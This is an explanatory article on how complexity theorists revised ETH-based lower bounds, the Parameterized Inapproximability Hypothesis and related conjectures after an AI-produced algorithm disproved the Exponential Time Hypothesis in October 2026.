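For Clique, an approximation algorithm with factor F(k) must find a clique of size k/F(k) in any graph that has one of size k. Chalermsook and colleagues ruled out FPT algorithms for every F that grows more slowly than k, so it is hard to find even a clique whose size increases with k, however slowly that size grows.

Only part of the Gap-ETH result for Clique is known to follow from FPT ≠ W[1]. Under that assumption, Lin ruled out FPT approximation within constant factors in 2021. A year later, Karthik and Subhash Khot ruled out factors of k^(1/H(k)) for every increasing computable function H, however slowly it grows. These factors are smaller than any fixed power of k, so their theorem does not cover F(k) = √k. The Gap-ETH proof no longer establishes hardness for factors of that size. More recent lower bounds on the exponent of n for approximating Clique assumed ETH, so they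 are no longer established either.

### The Parameterized Inapproximability Hypothesis

Many proofs in this area would be simpler if parameterized complexity had its own PCP theorem. The Parameterized Inapproximability Hypothesis (PIH) would serve as one. It concerns puzzles with k unknowns, n possible values for each, and conditions on pairs of unknowns. PIH states that no FPT algorithm with parameter k can distinguish puzzles that have a solution from those where every assignment violates at least a fixed fraction of the conditions, such as 1%.

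PIH was first shown to follow from Gap-ETH. Venkatesan Guruswami, Bingkai Lin, Xuandi Ren, Yican Sun and Kewen Wu then derived it from ETH in *Parameterized Inapproximability Hypothesis under ETH* (2023), the first proof from an assumption without a built-in gap. Both assumptions are false, so PIH again has no proof from any surviving standard assumption. But it has not been refuted. The October algorithms do not give an FPT algorithm for these puzzles, for the same reasons they do not give one for Clique.

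Replacing ETH with SH does not repair the proof. If f(k) grows fast enough, the resulting saving for 3-SAT is too small to contradict SH, which is also why SH restores only part of the bound for Clique.

The natural replacement would be a proof of PIH from FPT ≠ W[1], which PIH implies. Chen, Li and colleagues called this a major open problem even while ETH still seemed safe, and no such proof appears to exist yet. FPT ≠ W[1] does imply a weaker statement called Baby PIH, in which each unknown may take several values at once. A condition counts as satisfied if any combination of the listed values satisfies it. Under Baby PIH, for every constant r, no FPT algorithm can distinguish puzzles with an ordinary solution from those that cannot be solved even with r values per unknown. This does not imply PIH, because the gap is in the number of values per unknown rather than in the share of violated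 conditions.

Some approximation results still depend on the full Parameterized Inapproximability Hypothesis (PIH). Karthik and Lee (2024) report in *On Equivalence of Parameterized Inapproximability of k-Median, k-Max-Coverage, and 2-CSP* that PIH determines the best factor that FPT algorithms can achieve for k-Max-Coverage, the problem of choosing k sets that together cover as many elements as possible. The paper also gives a reduction in the opposite direction, so proving that k-Max-Coverage is W[1]-hard to approximate within some constant factor would establish PIH.

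## How researchers revised and reinterpreted published results

Researchers began adapting the literature on ETH within a day of OpenAI's announcement on 26 October 2026, although few of them understood the proof yet. OpenAI had asked Ryan Williams of MIT to lead the effort to understand, check and release the result. 许 (2026) reports in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, an article for China Science Daily, that Williams recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi, who had proposed ETH. OpenAI did not pay them or ask them to sign nondisclosure agreements. Impagliazzo found the first version completely unreadable, so the team prepared a clearer one before the release.

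### The message to the field

The three explained their role in an open letter to theoretical computer scientists, *Message to the TCS Community on ETH*. They wrote it while OpenAI was still planning the release, warned colleagues that their own names might appear in connection with it, and invited them to take part. They also wanted to discuss norms for AI contributions to research, according to *ШІ лабораторії Frontier стверджують, що їхні моделі спростували гіпотезу експоненціального часу* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of Williams's interview with TechCrunch. Under the plan, a working group would write a proof that people could read in full, and an online review meeting would follow before the end of 2026, then an in-person meeting in 2027.

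Williams had been a critic of OpenAI, and earlier in October had compared its mass release of mathematical proofs to a denial-of-service attack. Williams then pressed the company to support a conference, because many papers rely on ETH and Williams thought their authors needed to work out together how the foundations should change. Williams also asked whether the new algorithm made any cryptographic system unsafe. OpenAI had checked, and was fairly confident that it did not.

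### The first week

The table lists the main responses up to 1 November, as dated by Brunner and colleagues and by the posts themselves.

| Date | Response |
|---|---|
| 27 October, 6:29 a.m. | Scott Aaronson proposed Weak ETH in the 31st comment under a post about podcasts on the blog Shtetl-Optimized. |
| 27 October | Michael Lampis answered the question "How to salvage arguments that assume ETH" on a question-and-answer site. |
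| 27 October, 4:15 p.m. | Lampis commented on Aaronson's blog that Weak ETH cannot distinguish logarithmic factors in the exponent. |
| 27 October | Manurangsi posted a revised version of a 2017 paper, based on the same hypothesis under the name Almost-ETH. |
| 28 October | The ETH Group at UC San Diego extended the hypothesis from 3-SAT to k-SAT. Lance Fortnow wrote about the disproof on Computational Complexity. |
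| 29 October | Xiaoyu Li proposed hypotheses that keep some logarithmic factors. WIRED published its article on the disproof. |
| 30 October | Stefan Szeider proposed the k × k Clique Hypothesis. |
| 1 November | Bill Gasarch reflected on Computational Complexity about why people had believed ETH. |

The most widely used replacement, its main weakness and the first paper rewritten to use it all appeared on 27 October. In November, Brunner and colleagues showed that the replacement is equivalent to SH, and Molter worked out which bounds follow from FPT ≠ W[1].

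### One revised paper and no known withdrawals

As of early December, Manurangsi's paper on Densest k-Subgraph appears to be the only one on the preprint server arXiv revised because of the disproof, and none appears to have been withdrawn for that reason.

The previous version dated from April 2017. In the new one, Manurangsi changed "ETH-hardness" in the title to "Almost-ETH-Hardness" and added a footnote to explain that the old version had assumed ETH and Gap-ETH, "both of which are now known to be false", and to give the larger approximation ratios that these assumptions had supported. The main technical theorem bounds the number of edges in a graph built from a formula that is far from satisfiable. It involves no hypothesis about running times, so it needed no new assumption. Manurangsi uses the hypothesis only at the end, to choose the size of the graph.

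The disproof revealed no wrong proofs or unreliable data, the usual reasons for retracting a paper. "If ETH holds, Vertex Cover has no subexponential algorithm" is a correct theorem even though such an algorithm now exists. However, the conclusions that authors drew from their theorems, such as that an algorithm is essentially optimal, did become outdated. *Unconditional Boolean Dynamic Lower Bounds from Disjointness* (2026) describes the same situation for bounds based on 3SUM and All Pairs Shortest Paths. The reductions "remain valid" but have "no valid source of hardness".

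Replacing ETH with SH is not always enough to update a theorem. The new bound depends on the reduction's blowup, which often appears only in the proof, and sometimes a different proof is more convenient. Lokshtanov, Marx and Saurabh showed that, under ETH, Chromatic Number cannot be solved in 2^(o(k log k)) time on graphs of treewidth k. They needed an additional argument that enumerates colorings to gain the logarithmic factor in the exponent. SH cannot preserve that factor, so Brunner and colleagues need only the standard reduction from 3-SAT to 3-coloring for their bound. It produces a graph with O(s) vertices for a formula of size s, and a graph's treewidth is always smaller than its number of vertices.

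Researchers writing new papers also have to check whether the October algorithms make their own results obsolete. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* does this in one section and finds no sufficiently small translation into 3-SAT for any of the problems whose running times it lists. All of these problems require a connected solution except Paired Domination, which asks for a dominating set whose vertices can be divided into adjacent pairs. Recording each vertex's partner takes about n log n variables, which is also too many.

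Other researchers want to avoid hypotheses altogether. Chukhin writes that the disproofs "only underline the importance of unconditional lower bounds". Proving that every circuit for a problem is large would give such a bound, because a Turing machine that runs for T steps can be turned into a circuit of size O(T log T). But current techniques are far from proving this for general circuits, so Chukhin studies constant-depth circuits, in which the number of layers of gates does not grow with the input. The resulting bounds cannot be disproved as ETH was, but they do not rule out faster algorithms that are less restricted.

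### How much research was affected?

WIRED's headline on 29 October was "An AI breakthrough has made decades of computer science research 'irrelevant'". AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), published the next day, described AI in its headline as "roiling life's work". Brunner and colleagues replied to WIRED that the old lower bounds don't need to change much if one accepts slightly smaller exponents. Fortnow argued on Computational Complexity that the consequences of ETH and SETH may be true even though the hypotheses are false.

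Brunner and colleagues' paper lists old and new bounds in 19 rows, some covering several problems. Every row has a bound under SH. In 15 rows, the only loss from the old bound to the new one is an arbitrarily small reduction in the power. The other four, for Graph Homomorphism, k × k Clique, Chromatic Number and Vertex-Disjoint Paths, also lose a logarithmic factor.

"Not much" is a fair description of these changes, but it can hide the fact that some of the old bounds are now false. This is true of five rows:

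- 3-SAT itself;
- Positive 1-in-3-SAT;
- Positive Not-All-Equal 3-SAT, where no clause may have three equal variables;
- Vertex Cover, Independent Set and 3-coloring, in terms of the number of vertices;
- Vertex Cover, in terms of the budget k.

The last bound fails because a standard preprocessing step shrinks the graph to at most 2k vertices, so an algorithm that is subexponential in the number of vertices is also subexponential in k. For the other 14 rows, no known algorithm beats the old bound.

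Molter's comparison also has 19 rows, with similar results. Under FPT ≠ W[1], 15 bounds keep the old function in the exponent, although the cutoffs must be computable. One bound becomes stronger and three lose a logarithm. But both lists contain only bounds that their authors could recover, so the proportions do not apply to the whole literature.

WIRED's word "irrelevant" fits some results on neither list. The clearest case is the 2023 proof of the Parameterized Inapproximability Hypothesis, which assumed only ETH. The disproof also made some recent exponential-time algorithms obsolete.

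However, the disproof left much of the literature intact. Proofs of NP-hardness and W[1]-hardness never used ETH, and many exact bounds for treewidth still follow from CNF-SETH. Some of the research on ETH also has a new use, because the sparsification lemma and the old translations into 3-SAT are now parts of subexponential algorithms.

Fortnow's statement is correct but leaves out which consequences are still plausible. The Computational Complexity post gives three examples. The first, the bound for Clique in terms of vertices or edges, is false in both versions. The second, that finding a clique of size k takes more than f(k) · n^(o(k)) steps, is open.

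The third concerns orthogonal vectors. Two zero-one vectors are orthogonal if at least one of them is 0 in every coordinate. Under SETH, finding an orthogonal pair among n vectors takes about n² steps, even if the dimension d is only slightly larger than log n. In the standard reduction, each vector represents an assignment to half of a formula's N variables and each coordinate represents a clause, which gives about 2^(N/2) vectors. CNF-SETH therefore still rules out an algorithm that handles every dimension in time n^(2−ε) · d^(O(1)). But a dimension close to log n corresponds to a formula with roughly as many clauses as variables, which the October algorithms can solve in subexponential time. The reduction therefore no longer supports the quadratic bound for such small dimensions, although the bound may still be true.

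The 2026 textbook *Computational Intractability* contains both kinds of material. Fortnow refers readers to it for details of these three bounds. Brunner and colleagues, including its coauthor Erik Demaine, cite it for Schaefer's theorem, which identifies the NP-complete satisfiability problems and does not depend on ETH. Readers can still use the book's reductions, but to get a bound under SH they need to work out how much each reduction increases the instance size.

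### Why people had believed ETH

On 1 November, Gasarch, another of the book's authors, published a two-year-old text on the Computational Complexity blog that also covers ETH. Gasarch gave two reasons for believing the hypothesis. Many people had tried and failed to find a faster algorithm, and Gasarch personally thought ETH was true. Gasarch wished for a counterpart of the Cook–Levin theorem, which links SAT to every problem in NP, but doubted that one was possible.

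ETH did have something similar in the equivalences that Impagliazzo, Paturi and Zane proved. *Fixed-Parameter and Approximation Algorithms* (2013) mentions the reductions from 3-SAT to Clique, Vertex Cover and Independent Set, and calls the resulting evidence "enough to give some belief in the ETH". But failed attempts to speed up these problems were not independent evidence, because a single new idea was enough to make all of them subexponential.

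Experience with practical SAT algorithms could not have settled the question either, because the October algorithms are no faster than exhaustive search on any formula that fits into a computer. The same difficulty applies to SH. An algorithm that solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^0.9) steps would refute SH, but even without hidden constants, it would overtake the earlier record of 2^(0.386n) only at about 13,600 variables, where both would take more than 2^5000 steps.

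In the interview that Сизов reports, Williams doubted that OpenAI's algorithm was the best possible and said that every computer scientist should probably take P = NP a little more seriously.

In his post, Gasarch counts one success among four favorite hardness assumptions, the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns approximation and turned out to be true. As with ETH, very small savings were enough to refute the conjectures on 3SUM and All Pairs Shortest Paths. The new algorithm for 3SUM takes O(n^1.9992) steps instead of O(n^2), which saves less than 2% on a billion numbers if one ignores constants. The one for All Pairs Shortest Paths with integer weights takes O(n^2.9995) instead of O(n^3).

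For 3SUM, Computational Complexity suggests conjecturing that no algorithm has an exponent below 1.5, "at least until AI gives" one. For 3-SAT, it suggests assuming only that 2^(n^c) steps are not enough for some constant c between 0 and 1. This is weaker than SH, which makes the same claim for every such c. Gasarch adds that one can see the disproofs as good news, because every problem equivalent to 3SUM now also has an algorithm faster than n².
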